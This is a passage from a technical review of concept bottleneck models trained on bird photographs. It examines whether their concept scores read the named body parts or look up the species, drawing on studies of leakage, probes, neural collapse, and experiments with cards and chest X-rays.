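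Recolouring can't change a bill's shape or turn a plain wing into a striped one. Pasting in the part from another bird makes such changes possible, but may leave a visible seam or light falling from the wrong side. Pasting in the same part from another bird of the same species controls for these flaws. An image generator blends the new part in more smoothly, but may alter the rest of the picture without anyone noticing. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) checks for unwanted alterations automatically. A program outlines the region that should change, and an edit passes only if the image has changed enough inside the outline and very little outside it.

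Replacing a part other than the one the concept names can also help to separate class lookup from correlated-part reading. Suppose two species look much alike but differ in their bills and crown colours, and one is given the other's bill, with its crown left visible and unchanged. If the crown-colour score moves towards the other species' value, the bill must be affecting it. In CUB, this could still be because bill shape and crown colour are correlated. But if the two are unrelated across the remaining species, as one could arrange with artificial birds, the new bill has most likely changed the score by making the bird look like a different species.

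## How much of the class can be read from the concept scores?

One can also leave the photograph alone and measure how much the concept scores reveal about the species. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier that learns to name the species from the scores while the concept predictor stays fixed:

1. Run the trained concept predictor on the training photographs and save the 112 scores for each.
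2. Train a linear classifier to predict the species from the saved scores alone.
3. Run both on new photographs and record how often the classifier is right.

If the probe predicts the class correctly 70% of the time, the concept scores contain at least enough information to reach that accuracy. A more flexible classifier might be more accurate.

Class information can enter the scores by two routes: through the class loss in joint training, and through class-level labels under any training method.

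### One concept at a time

Knee X-rays allow the first route to be studied separately, because each image has its own concept labels. For each of ten concepts, Margeloiu and colleagues trained a CBM with only that concept in the bottleneck, so its label predictor had a single number from which to predict the grade. They compared the results with those of a predictor that received the concept's true value. If a score conveyed only its concept, the CBM should do no better than this predictor. The table gives the typical error in the grade.

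| Model | Error with one concept (lowest to highest) | Error with all ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44 to 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Predictor given the true concept | 0.59 to 0.80 | 0.16 |

The joint model's error is lower than the true concept's in all ten cases, by 0.22 on average, and is nearly as low with one concept as with ten. The single score must therefore have contained most of the information about the grade that the network could extract, whatever concept it was supposed to represent.

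With all ten concepts, joint training has no advantage over sequential training. The ten true values nearly determine the grade, so extra information adds less. The one-concept models show the effect of the class loss when the concepts omit most of the information relevant to the class. Margeloiu and colleagues note that the result also depends on the weight of the concept loss.

The sequential model's error is lower than the true concept's in nine of the ten cases and equal in the other, with an average difference of 0.05. Its concept predictor was trained without the class loss, so a score can contain a little more information than its concept even without that loss.

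### Why a score says more than yes or no

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this with an extreme example in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits and trained a network on the concepts "is 4" and "is 5", which were then false for every image. A second network predicted from the first network's two concept scores whether each digit was odd or even. It reached 69% accuracy, compared with the 50% expected if the scores carried no more information than the true labels, which are useless for this task.

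Their explanation is that a score depends on how far the image lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no". A digit that looks a little like a 4 gets a slightly higher "is 4" score than one that looks nothing like it, and these differences help separate odd digits from even ones.

One possible remedy is to replace each score with a yes or no. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) tried this on a similar digit task in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, and accuracy fell from 67% to about 50%. According to Saralajew and colleagues, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) also reported that continuous scores can carry class information that yes-or-no predictions lack. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that yes-or-no concepts can also convey more than one would expect if there are enough of them.

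With class-level labels on CUB, rounding the concept scores removes almost none of the class information. Saralajew and colleagues fitted probes to the scores of their joint CBM and got 69.0% species accuracy from the continuous scores and 68.5% from the rounded ones. Most of the class information is in the pattern of yes and no, as one would expect when every species has a different pattern.

### Two measures of leakage

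Two papers from 2025 propose measures of leakage based on *mutual information*, written $I$, which is how much knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another. $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the class $y$ before one knows any other variable.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, compare each score $\hat c_j$ with its true label $c_j$:

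$$\mathrm{CTL}_j = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c_j;\, y) - I(c_j;\, y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

CTL stands for concepts-task leakage. With 200 equally common species, $H(y)$ is about 7.6 bits. If 20 of the species have a black crown, the true "black crown" label gives 0.47 bits of information about the species, or 6% of $H(y)$. A "black crown" score that took a different value for each species would give all 7.6 bits, so its CTL would be 1 − 0.06 = 0.94.

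Parisini and colleagues checked the measure by replacing all the scores with the true concepts. A label predictor that relies on leaked information should then do worse than one trained on the true concepts. Across their CBMs on CUB, this gap had a correlation of 0.72 with CTL. Even perfect accuracy doesn't rule out leakage. On computer-generated images of coloured shapes, two of their models predicted every concept and class correctly, but one lost 67 percentage points of class accuracy when given the true concepts. The two differed only in the weight of the concept loss during training. Raising that weight reduced leakage but didn't eliminate it.

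Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, take all the concepts together:

$$I(y;\, \hat c \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c,\, c)$$

One way to estimate leakage is to train two classifiers to predict the class, one on the true concepts and the other on the true concepts plus the concept scores. The estimate is how much the scores improve the prediction. In synthetic data with a known amount of leakage, the estimate mostly rose and fell with the true amount, but it was sometimes negative, which true leakage can't be.

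Neither measure can detect a perfect class lookup on CUB's class-level labels, because both were designed to find information that the labels lack, and such a lookup adds none. The 112 true labels together identify the species, so $H(y \mid c)$ is zero, and the measure of Makonnen and colleagues is zero for every model. CTL can be positive, because a single label doesn't identify the species. But a network that recognised every species and returned its row of labels would have scores identical to the true labels, and so a CTL of zero.

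### Training without a class loss

Saralajew and colleagues tested how much class information enters by the second route. They trained concept predictors on class-level labels with no class loss, then fitted probes to the frozen scores. One predictor used ResNet50, an ordinary image network, and the others used BagNets with three patch sizes. They also trained one BagNet jointly. The figures are percentages.

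| Network | Patch width in pixels | Class loss | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | most or all of the image | no | 95.8 | 72.1 |
| BagNet | 33 | no | 90.4 | 42.8 |
| BagNet | 17 | no | 84.0 | 32.0 |
| BagNet | 9 | no | 76.2 | 15.9 |
| BagNet | 33 | yes | 70.6 | 55.0 |

A probe on the ResNet50 scores predicts the species correctly about as often as the joint CBM did in the same audit (72.6%). Training without the class loss therefore doesn't keep species information out of the scores if the concept labels already contain it.

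As the patches shrink, the probe's accuracy falls sharply. Saralajew and colleagues conclude, plausibly, that most of the class information in the ResNet50 scores comes from visual context beyond a local patch. But concept accuracy falls too. ResNet50 gets about 5 of the 112 concepts wrong per photograph, the 33-pixel BagNet 11, and the 9-pixel BagNet 27. A patch 9 pixels wide can't show the shape of a bill or the pattern of a wing, so even a model that read every concept from the correct part of the bird would lose class information with patches that small. We can't tell from the table how much of the fall in the probe's accuracy comes from losing the rest of the bird and how much from seeing each part badly.

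The last row is an example of the first route. Adding the class loss to the 33-pixel BagNet raised the probe's accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%, which is worse than always predicting "absent". The scores still contain some information about their concepts, because a photograph with a given concept gets a higher score for it than one without it about 72% of the time, compared with 83% before the class loss was added.

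Saralajew and colleagues note that they did not test every combination of settings, so we don't know what the class loss would do to this ResNet50 model. They also note that changing the network may change more than the patch size. Other design choices can have a large effect too. In the models in the table, each concept has its own set of features. When all the concepts shared one set, the 33-pixel BagNet's probe accuracy fell from 43% to 21%, although the patches were the same size. They attribute the drop to how these models score concepts by direction, which makes it hard for one shared vector to match several concepts at once.

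The probes are imprecise. For the 33-pixel BagNet without the class loss, rounding the scores to yes or no raised the probe's accuracy from 42.8% to 46.0%. Rounding can't add information, so the probe on the continuous scores must have missed some. Gaps of a few percentage points in these results therefore mean little.

### Information that the scores don't show

Saralajew and colleagues tested how much a CEM's predictions depend on the vectors behind its scores by comparing each model's own species accuracy with that of a probe on its displayed scores.

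| Model and labels | Own accuracy | Probe on scores | Gap | Probe on vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM, class-level | 76.9 | 69.7 | 7.2 | 75.0 |
| CEM, image-level | 67.5 | 52.2 | 15.3 | 68.6 |
| Joint CBM, class-level | 72.6 | 69.0 | 3.6 | – |
| Joint CBM, image-level | 58.2 | 57.2 | 1.0 | – |

The plain CBM serves as a control because its label predictor receives only the concept scores, so its gap of 3.6 points probably comes from the probe rather than from information that bypasses the scores. Saralajew and colleagues suggest that part of this gap arises because the label predictor was trained together with the image network, while they fitted the probe afterwards. Some of the CEM's gap of 7.2 points may have the same cause. Its gap of 15.3 points with image-level labels is much harder to explain that way, especially since a probe on the vectors recovers the missing accuracy.

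So a user who reads a CEM's scores doesn't see everything behind its prediction, though this is a separate problem from class lookup.

### Where joint models put the extra information

The Alignment Forum post on hidden information in concept layers compares sequential and joint models on CUB, using image-level labels, to examine what the class loss adds. The sequential model classified about 40% of test photographs correctly, close to the 37.5% that Saralajew and colleagues got from the annotators' answers alone. The joint models reached about 70%.

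Two joint models trained separately encoded the extra information in much the same way. Both started from the same pretrained image network, with new concept and class layers, and accuracy barely changed when the scores of one model were passed to the label predictor of the other. The agreement was weaker when the models were trained with different weights on the concept loss, and it disappeared when the image networks were trained from scratch, so the shared pretraining probably accounts for much of it.

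The joint models' scores differed most from the sequential model's on low-entropy concepts, which are nearly always absent or nearly always present. The post's explanation is that these concepts carry little information in the sequential model, so the joint models' scores can carry more. For example, if only 2% of birds have a red crown, a network can vary the "red crown" score between 0.01 and 0.04 without raising the concept loss much, and the label predictor can use that variation to tell species apart. The relationship appeared in all the comparisons, but its strength varied a lot, and the post presents the work as unfinished.

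Another result suggests that some of the extra information is carried by the concepts' ordinary meanings rather than in code. The sequential model's label predictor did better on the joint models' scores than on the scores it was trained on. It had learned to associate a high "black crown" score with species that have black crowns, so the joint models' scores must have conveyed some of the extra information through the same associations. The joint models may have given each bird the attributes typical of its species, as in class lookup, or the class loss may have helped them recognize each bird's attributes more reliably than the noisy concept labels alone could.

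### Compared with what?

True concepts identify the species, which is why people chose them for the bottleneck. A probe's success at predicting the species from the concept scores is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a fault. The probe's accuracy is informative only when compared with the accuracy that the true concepts would give, and CUB has two very different candidates for that baseline.

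With class-level labels, the true concepts identify every species, so the reference accuracy is 100% and the 72% from the ResNet50 scores is too low. With the annotators' image-level answers, the reference is 37.5%, and 72% looks far too high. Neither comparison is fair, because the class-level labels describe legs that are hidden in the photograph and wrongly give the female goldfinch a black cap, while the image-level labels contain mistakes and leave out shades and exact shapes. A fair reference would need careful, graded labels of what each photograph shows, which CUB doesn't have.

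Even if the probe's accuracy clearly exceeded a fair reference, that would not show where the information came from. Male goldfinches and male Wilson's warblers both have yellow breasts and black caps. Suppose the "black crown" score is usually 0.97 for the goldfinch and 0.93 for the warbler (invented figures), so a probe can use it to tell them apart. The difference may come from the shape of the cap, which reaches the bill in the goldfinch but stops above a yellow forehead in the warbler. It may instead come from the goldfinch's barred wings, or from the network having recognised the species. The probe would be equally accurate in all three cases. The same problem affects probes on hidden layers, which the next section covers.

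A low result can be more informative. If a good probe could barely identify the species from the concept scores, the concept predictor could hardly be recognising the species and returning its row of concept labels. None of the ResNet-based models that Saralajew and colleagues trained on class-level labels comes close to such a low result.

### Is leakage always bad?

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary, because real concept sets are usually incomplete. If a model has to recognise reptiles but has no concept for scales, its label predictor can be accurate only if it gets information about scales some other way.

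He calls leakage *benign* if it fills such gaps without disturbing the concepts. Suppose each concept's representation $\hat c_j$ splits into a part $\bar c_j$ that carries the concept, which a person can correct, and a remainder $r_j$. Benign leakage has to meet two conditions:

$$I(y;\, r \mid c) \approx I(y;\, x \mid c), \qquad I(y;\, \bar c_j \mid r_j,\, \hat c_{-j}) \approx I(y;\, c_j \mid c_{-j})$$

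Here $r$ stands for all the remainders together, and the subscript $-j$ means all concepts except $j$. The first condition requires the remainders to contain everything in the image $x$ that helps predict the class but is missing from the concepts. The second requires what concept $j$ adds about the class to stay in $\bar c_j$, so that correcting it has the right effect.

To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a third loss, which measures the class error after the true concepts replace the predicted ones. He tested it on CUB with only 22 of the 112 concepts. An independent CBM named the right species 47.6% of the time. A model with 500 extra unlabelled units beside the 22 concepts reached 73.3%. Its concept scores were about as accurate as the independent CBM's, and correcting those scores improved its predictions. For each species, the five concepts with the largest weights in its label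 predictor included an average of 4.3 of the independent CBM's top five. Without the added loss, the average was 2.0.

This is good evidence against the general claim that a leaky model can't respond properly to corrections. But Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that with 22 concepts and without the added loss, several leaky models almost stopped responding to corrections. He also concedes that benign leakage doesn't guarantee a good response, because the response also depends on the label predictor. He regards shortcut learning, in which a model relies on spurious correlations, as a legitimate concern but sets it aside as a general problem of neural networks.

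Class lookup is a shortcut of this kind, so the defence doesn't cover it. His tests can't detect it either, because the concept accuracy and the corrections both use CUB's class-level labels, which a lookup reproduces. On the full set of 112 concepts, a perfect lookup even meets both conditions for benign leakage. It meets the first because, as he notes, that set describes the species completely by construction, which leaves no gap for the remainders to fill. Its scores equal the true labels, so it meets the second exactly.

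Saralajew and colleagues agree that leakage can be benign, but they consider CUB incomplete in practice because the attributes annotators recorded for a photograph often aren't enough to identify the species. They add that to judge whether a model's leakage is benign, one must know where the extra information comes from and whether the concept scores remain grounded.

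## Does the network form a class representation before the concepts?

A probe can show that the concept scores contain information about the species, but not whether the network identified the species before computing them. Showing that it did requires evidence of three things. Some layer before the concept scores must represent the species. The concepts must not already be available in that layer, since otherwise the network could have worked out the species from them. And the concept scores must depend on the network's representation of the species, because a network can contain information that it doesn't use.

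"Before" can mean earlier in the layers or earlier in training, and the two orders can differ. A beginner learns to recognise a goldfinch by checking for the black cap, the barred wings and the cone-shaped bill. Years later she recognises it at a glance and could tell you the shape of its bill from the species, without having looked. A network could likewise learn the concepts first and later compute them from the class, so the order in which it learned the class and the concepts is weak evidence about the order in which it computes them.

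### Why training might group photographs by species

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, describe a pattern that makes an internal class representation plausible. They trained three types of image classifier on seven datasets and kept going after the networks had stopped making mistakes on the training images. They then looked at the last-layer features, the list of numbers from which a network computes its answer. Images of the same class ended up with nearly identical features. If $h_{i,s}$ is the feature vector of image $i$ in class $s$, and $\mu_s$ is the average for that class, the variation within classes shrinks towards zero:

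$$\Sigma_W = \mathrm{Ave}_{i,s}\,\big(h_{i,s} - \mu_s\big)\big(h_{i,s} - \mu_s\big)^{\top} \to 0$$

The class averages, measured from the overall average, also spread out until they have equal lengths and are separated by equal angles. With 200 classes, every pair would be almost at right angles. Papyan and colleagues call the whole pattern *neural collapse*.

Their networks predicted one class per image, whereas a concept predictor gives 112 separate yes-or-no answers. But class-level labels give every photograph of a species the same 112 targets, and a short argument suggests that this should have a similar effect. Suppose that training could choose the feature vector $h$ of each photograph freely, with a small penalty $\eta$ on its length. For given weights $w_j$ and $b_j$ in the concept layer, the best $h$ for a photograph with labels $c$ minimises

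$$\sum_j L_C\big(\sigma(w_j^{\top} h + b_j),\, c_j\big) + \eta\, \lVert h \rVert^2$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes each score into the range from 0 to 1. With the usual cross-entropy loss, this expression has exactly one minimum, and its position depends only on $c$. All goldfinch photographs have the same $c$, so they should all get the same features, and since no two species have the same row of labels, each species should get its own.

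This is an inference about CBMs, not a finding. A real network's features can't be arbitrary, because the network has to compute them from the pixels.

### Has anyone observed collapse with several labels?

Li, Li and colleagues (2023) ran the closest experiments, in *Neural Collapse in Multi-label Learning with Pick-all-label Loss*. They trained networks on images with one or more labels, such as "bird" and "cat", based on standard datasets of small pictures and digits. Images with the same set of labels again ended up with nearly the same features. The features for "bird and cat" pointed in the same direction as the sum of the features for "bird" alone and "cat" alone.

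Their loss divides a fixed total probability among the labels, while a CBM scores each concept separately. Their images also had only a few labels each, while a typical CUB species has about twenty of the 112 attributes, many of them strongly correlated. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Label Imbalance Shapes Geometry*, extended the theory to labels that are correlated and unequally common. They found that the features for a combination of labels are then a weighted sum of the single-label features, with weights that depend on how common each label is. But they kept the earlier loss and tested the theory only on synthetic data. Their guarantees also weaken if the labels hardly vary in some direction, as can happen with strong correlations.

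Regression also resembles concept prediction in that a network can have several separate numerical targets. *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression* (2024) reports that the last-layer features then keep only about as many dimensions as there are targets, but only with regularisation, such as the length penalty above. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) extends the finding to earlier layers. None of these papers measures collapse in a CBM trained on birds.

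Even if a CBM's features did collapse, that would not establish class lookup. Every goldfinch photograph would produce the same features, and a probe could read the species from them perfectly, but those features could equally be described as a summary of the goldfinch's 112 attributes. A network that read every part correctly would group all birds that match their species' row of attributes in the same way.

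The spacing of the groups might help to tell these descriptions apart. In an ordinary classifier with collapsed features, two sparrow species are as far apart as a sparrow and a pelican. In a concept predictor, two sparrow species that share 108 of their 112 labels need almost the same scores, and the penalty on length discourages differences in their features beyond what those scores require. If the argument above is right, groups with similar attributes should be close together. This spacing would look more like a code for attributes than a list of species, although the network could still have produced it by identifying the species in an earlier layer.

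There are also reasons to expect only partial collapse. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) notes that collapse develops gradually, beginning before the training error reaches zero. Saralajew and colleagues stopped training their CBMs based on concept accuracy on validation images, so collapse may not have been complete. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) gives an example in which the features of new images don't collapse the way those of the training images do.

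Features can also retain differences between individuals of the same class. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged the ten classes of a standard image dataset into five pairs and trained a network on the five merged labels. The features appeared to collapse into five groups, but small differences remained, and clustering could use them to recover the original ten classes with 93% accuracy on test images. Male and female goldfinches may likewise have slightly different features even if the network gives them the same concept scores.

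### Probing every layer

A more direct test is to probe the layers one by one. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) describes *linear concept probes*, which use the output of one hidden layer to separate images with a concept from images without it. Training a probe for each concept and another for the species at every layer would show where each becomes accurate. Repeating this on copies of the network saved during training would show whether the network learns the concepts or the species first.

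Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2020), in *Now You See Me (CME)*, did part of this on CUB, but with an ordinary species classifier instead of a CBM. The classifier, an Inception-v3 network trained without concept labels, had a species accuracy of 82.7%. They fitted concept probes to its layers, using class-level labels for 15 photographs per species. Among the single-layer probes, the one on the output of the last convolutional block performed best, so the concepts were easiest to read close to the network's species output.

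These probes had an average F1 score of 85.9%, compared with 92% for the concept predictor of a sequential CBM. (F1 combines the share of reported concepts that are correct with the share of present concepts that the probe finds, so always answering "absent" scores zero.) The classifier was never taught the concepts, and an accurate probe is poor evidence that one of its layers represents them, because a probe trained on class-level labels can infer the concepts from the class. If the classifier's features identify a goldfinch, for example, the probe only has to learn that goldfinches have black crowns.

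Kazhdan and colleagues also tested networks on drawings whose shape, size and position varied independently. Probes recovered the properties a network needed for its task much better than the others. Size, for example, was of little use to a network trained to name shapes. In CUB, the class-level labels tie every concept to the species, so this contrast disappears.

For the same reason, comparing the two sets of probes could mislead. Probes can predict the species from a layer that contains all the concepts, and the concepts from a layer that contains the species. Both sets would therefore become accurate at about the same layer, whichever the network forms first. Their accuracies are also on different scales, because always answering "absent" gets most concept labels right, while guessing hardly ever gets the species right. If a layer gives 40% for species and 90% for concepts, we can't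 say which is more fully formed.

One could compare the two kinds of probe on the same scale by using the concept probes' answers to pick the species with the closest row. If a direct species probe did much better than this at some layer, the species would be easier to read there than the attributes. Even then, the species probe might be relying on details that the concept list leaves out, such as the exact outline of the cap.

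Birds that differ from their species' row would be more informative. Suppose that a probe on an early layer correctly detects that a female goldfinch has no black crown, but the final "black crown" score is high. Later layers would then have overridden correct information about her crown. To test for this, one would have to train the probe on labels for individual birds, including birds of the same species with and without black crowns. Otherwise, the probe would also learn the species' row.

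Saralajew and colleagues probed the concept scores of a plain CBM, but they note that they have no matching probe for the features from which those scores are computed. Margeloiu, Bader and their colleagues did not compare species and concept probes across layers or during training in their tests.

### Removing the species from the features

Probes show what a layer contains, but not whether the concept scores depend on it. To test that, one could remove the species information from the layer's features and see what happens to the scores. Each difference between two species' average features, $\mu_s - \mu_t$, is a direction in feature space. One would delete those directions from every photograph's features and let the rest of the network compute the concept scores.

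If a score survived, it would seem not to need the species. But with class-level labels, a concept score can't survive this in the last layer, however the network computed it. Let $P$ be the operation that deletes all the differences between species averages. Afterwards $P\mu_s$ is the same for every species, so before squeezing, the average score for concept $j$,

$$w_j^{\top} P \mu_s + b_j$$

is the same too. The average "black crown" score would be equal for goldfinches and for canaries. A network that had carefully examined every crown would fail as badly as one that had looked up the species, because having a black crown is one of the ways in which species differ.

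Species and concepts share much of the same information. Kazhdan and colleagues found that a linear model given the true values of only 32 concepts could predict the species correctly more than 96% of the time. Removing the information that identifies the species therefore also removes much of the information about the concepts.

A gentler version would intervene several layers earlier and delete fewer directions. For "black crown", it would delete the differences among species with black crowns, and separately the differences among species without them, but keep the difference between the two groups. A network that detects the crown directly might still predict the concept correctly, while one that relies on identifying the exact species should do worse. But these deletions would also remove most of the layer's information about wings, bills and breasts. The score could therefore fall because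 the network had inferred the crown from other parts, without identifying the species. In practice, the deletions might also damage the crown's own direction. One should at least compare the result with the effect of deleting the same number of random directions.

A score that holds up after the directions are deleted can also mislead, because the network may also represent the species in a form those directions don't capture. The directions may not be reliable either. In *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2024) represented each concept by a vector, either from a linear probe or from a CEM, and checked which other concepts had the most similar vectors. On CUB, the most similar concepts changed considerably when they retrained the same kind of model from a different random start. They studied directions for concepts, not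 species, but the result is a reason to repeat any such test on several trained models.

The published tests of CBMs on CUB by Margeloiu, Raman, Bader, Saralajew and their colleagues do not include this one. They change the image or read the scores, but do not read or change the features in between.

### Males and females of one species

One test compares birds of the same species that look different, and it needs no access to the hidden layers. Male and female goldfinches should get the same score for "black crown" if the network derives the concept from the species alone, but males should score much higher if it uses the visible crown. The photographs are unedited, so painted edges and generated birds can't affect the result.

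CUB doesn't record a bird's sex, so someone would have to sort the photographs by eye and keep only those that show the crown. The photographs must also be new to the network, because it may have memorised individual training images. As a control, one would compare the scores for concepts that both sexes share, such as "cone-shaped bill".

The control matters because a lookup can produce a difference between the sexes. Female goldfinches are duller, so the network may classify them less confidently. Suppose, for illustration, that it gives males a 95% probability of being goldfinches and females 60%, with the rest going to species without black crowns. A lookup's "black crown" score would then fall from 0.95 to 0.60 without using the crown. Its score for a cone-shaped bill should also fall if the alternatives are thin-billed warblers. If only the crown score falls, uncertainty about the species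 is a poor explanation.

A clear difference in the crown score alone would be strong evidence that the predictor doesn't use only the species. It would not prove that the predictor uses the crown, since male goldfinches also have brighter breasts and blacker wings. The network may even have grouped males and females separately, as the experiment with merged classes suggests it could, and learned different concept scores for each group.

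If males and females got the same high score, the predictor would be outputting the species' attribute even when the visible crown contradicts it, as class-level labels train it to do. But this wouldn't show that the network represents each species internally. It may have learned to give that label to small yellowish birds with barred wings, whatever their crowns look like.

Neither the main experiments of Saralajew and colleagues nor the tests by Margeloiu, Raman, Bader and their colleagues compare the scores of males and females. This is a pity, because the photographs already exist and the comparison needs only a trained model and time to sort them.

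### Species the network has never seen

One can also test the network on a class left out of training. If the training set contains no goldfinches, the network can't have learned to look up a goldfinch's attributes from its class, but it can still recognise a black crown if it learned about black crowns from other birds.

The idea comes from *zero-shot learning*, in which a system has to recognise a class from a description instead of example images. *Zero Shot Recognition with Unreliable Attributes* (2014) explains that a system can learn attributes such as "black" or "has ears" from familiar classes, and a person can then describe a new class as a combination of them. The paper reports that, in practice, attributes are often harder to learn accurately than the classes themselves. If that is also true of birds, class lookup is more plausible, because it may be easier for a network to learn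 the species and get the attributes from it.

*An Empirical Study and Analysis of Generalized Zero-Shot Learning for Object Recognition* (2016) provides a suitable way to divide the CUB photographs. It keeps some species out of training and holds back 20% of the photographs of the other species. The test set contains both, so one can compare new photographs of familiar species with photographs of unfamiliar ones. The study measures how often a system names the right class, but for a CBM one would measure concept accuracy on the two groups.

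A high average on the unfamiliar species wouldn't rule out a lookup, because a lookup could return the row of the most similar familiar bird. For a male goldfinch, that might be Wilson's warbler. The lookup would then get the yellow breast and black crown right but the bill wrong, because the warbler's is thin and the goldfinch's is cone-shaped. A better test therefore looks at the concepts on which the new species differs from the familiar species it most resembles. If the scores for those concepts match the new bird, a lookup of familiar species can't easily explain them.

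Failure would be harder to interpret. As with the edited birds in SUB, a network that does use the bill may still fail because the combination of parts is new. The training set may also contain too few cone-shaped bills for the network to recognise one from a different angle. Holding out a whole family of birds would make lookup less useful, but it would also make the parts less similar to those in training.

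Success would show that the network can read a concept from the picture when it has no row of concept labels to return, but not that it does so for the species it knows. It might read the features of an unfamiliar bird's bill from the picture but infer those of a familiar bird's bill from its species.

There seems to be no published test of this kind designed to detect class lookup in a CBM. Bogani and colleagues came close when they tested two unseen sparrows, but they did not check whether the scores matched the new sparrows or the rows for similar birds.

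## Which changes to labels, data or architecture make the predictor use the part?

Another way to investigate why concept scores don't depend on the parts they name is to change the labels, the training images or the network, and test whether the scores then do. If changing only one thing makes the scores depend on those parts, it presumably mattered, but it need not have been the original cause. For example, training a network on the wing's location may make its wing scores depend on the wing, whatever made them depend on something else before.

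### Correct labels, but always the same cards

Furby and colleagues suspected two causes: concept labels that don't match the picture, and concepts that always appear together. To study co-occurrence without wrong labels, they generated pictures of three playing cards in a row, with varying sizes, angles and backgrounds. The concepts are the individual cards, such as "four of clubs", and the class is the rank of the hand in three-card poker. They made three sets of 10,000 pictures:

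- *Random cards* draws each hand at random from the full pack of 52, so the cards are uncorrelated.
- *Poker cards* also uses the full pack but shows each rank equally often, so some cards appear together more than others.
- *Class-level poker cards* uses only 11 cards and one fixed hand per class.

| Class | Cards in every class-level picture |
|---|---|
| Straight flush | 2, 3 and 4 of hearts |
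| Three of a kind | 4 of clubs, 4 of diamonds, 4 of spades |
| Straight | 3 of hearts, 4 of clubs, 5 of diamonds |
| Flush | 4, 6 and 9 of diamonds |
| Pair | 5 of clubs, 5 of diamonds, 10 of hearts |
| High card | 4 of spades, 5 of diamonds, 10 of hearts |

Unlike birds of one species in CUB, all class-level pictures of a flush show the same three cards, so their class-level labels are correct.

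The CBMs got more than 99.9% of the concept labels right on each set. Furby and colleagues then used Layer-wise Relevance Propagation to find which pixels raised each score, and calculated what share of the positive relevance on the three cards fell on the card named by the concept. An even spread would be a third. On random cards and poker cards, the share was between 70% and 80% for most concepts. For an ordinary network trained without concept labels, it was 30% to 40%.

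On the class-level cards, the share was low for most concepts and high for only three: the four of clubs, the four of spades and the five of clubs. Furby and colleagues attribute the high shares for the two fours to the variety of cards that appear with them. The four of clubs, for example, appears with different cards in different classes, so the network can learn which pixels belong to its label. But the five of diamonds also appears in three different hands, and the network still didn't learn to use its pixels.

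The list of hands suggests a more specific explanation, that the network used the most distinctive card in a hand to score the other cards too, much as the patch-limited model used the bird's head. Some cards identify the class by themselves. The five of clubs appears only in the pair, the six and nine of diamonds only in the flush, and the two and four of hearts only in the straight flush. The three concepts with a high share are exactly the cards that never appear with another card that identifies the class. In the pair, the scores for the five of diamonds and the ten of hearts both drew on the five of clubs.

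This looks like class lookup, but correlated-part reading would produce the same maps, because the five of clubs also predicts the ten of hearts directly. Either way, the result shows that correct labels are not enough to make the predictor use the part. The saliency method alone can't explain the difference, since Furby and colleagues used the same method and the same kind of network on all three sets. They changed the number of cards and the number of hands together, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two.

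### Chest X-rays

The evidence from real images is weaker. Furby and colleagues trained CBMs on CheXpert (224,316 chest X-rays), with 13 concepts such as "fracture" and "pleural effusion" (fluid around the lungs). A program extracted the training labels from radiologists' reports. For the class-level versions, they kept only the most common combination of three, four or five concepts, so that those concepts always appeared together.

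A model trained on class-level labels produced nearly the same saliency map for every finding in an X-ray, while one trained on each X-ray's own labels produced maps that differed between findings. But the second model's maps often missed the areas that radiologists had outlined, and on average no more than about 40% of the relevance fell inside them. The class-level model did better for some findings, such as lung opacity. Furby and colleagues point out that a model which uses one region for every finding will score well on findings that occur in that region.

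The class-level versions were also much smaller (the one with five findings had 636 X-rays), so the amount of data changed along with the co-occurrence. The labels for individual X-rays contain mistakes, partly because Furby and colleagues counted every uncertain finding as present.

### Training on more combinations

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* tests variety more directly. Raman and colleagues kept between 25% and 100% of the concept combinations in the training set, discarded all images with the other combinations, and used locality intervention, the milder of their measures for real photographs, to see how steady each concept score was. In symbols, it is

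$$\frac{1}{k} \sum_j \ \max_{x' :\ c'_j = c_j} \big| g_j(x') - g_j(x) \big|$$

where $x'$ is another real image with the same label for concept $j$. If a goldfinch gets 0.97 for "black crown" and the lowest score among other black-crowned birds is 0.60 (invented figures), the difference for that concept is 0.37. A model that reads only the crown should score both birds about equally, whatever their wings and bills look like.

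More combinations made the scores steadier. Half of the combinations were enough to lower the measure to the values given earlier for the drawings (0.06) and CUB (0.14), and to 0.14 on COCO.

Raman and colleagues conclude that diverse training data helps a predictor tell concepts apart. This fits the card experiments, but discarding combinations also discards images, and a network trained on fewer images may be less accurate. If the CUB labels are class-level, as the usual 112 attributes suggest, each combination is one species' set of labels. A model trained on half the combinations has then never seen half the species, which could alone make its scores for those birds erratic. A perfect class lookup would get a value of zero, so the fall on CUB could even mean that the model had learned the label sets of more species.

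### Changing how the network trains

Raman and colleagues also tried to fix the problem without changing the data. They used drawings with two shapes and measured locality leakage, the largest change in a concept's score that an optimiser can cause by altering pixels outside the concept's region.

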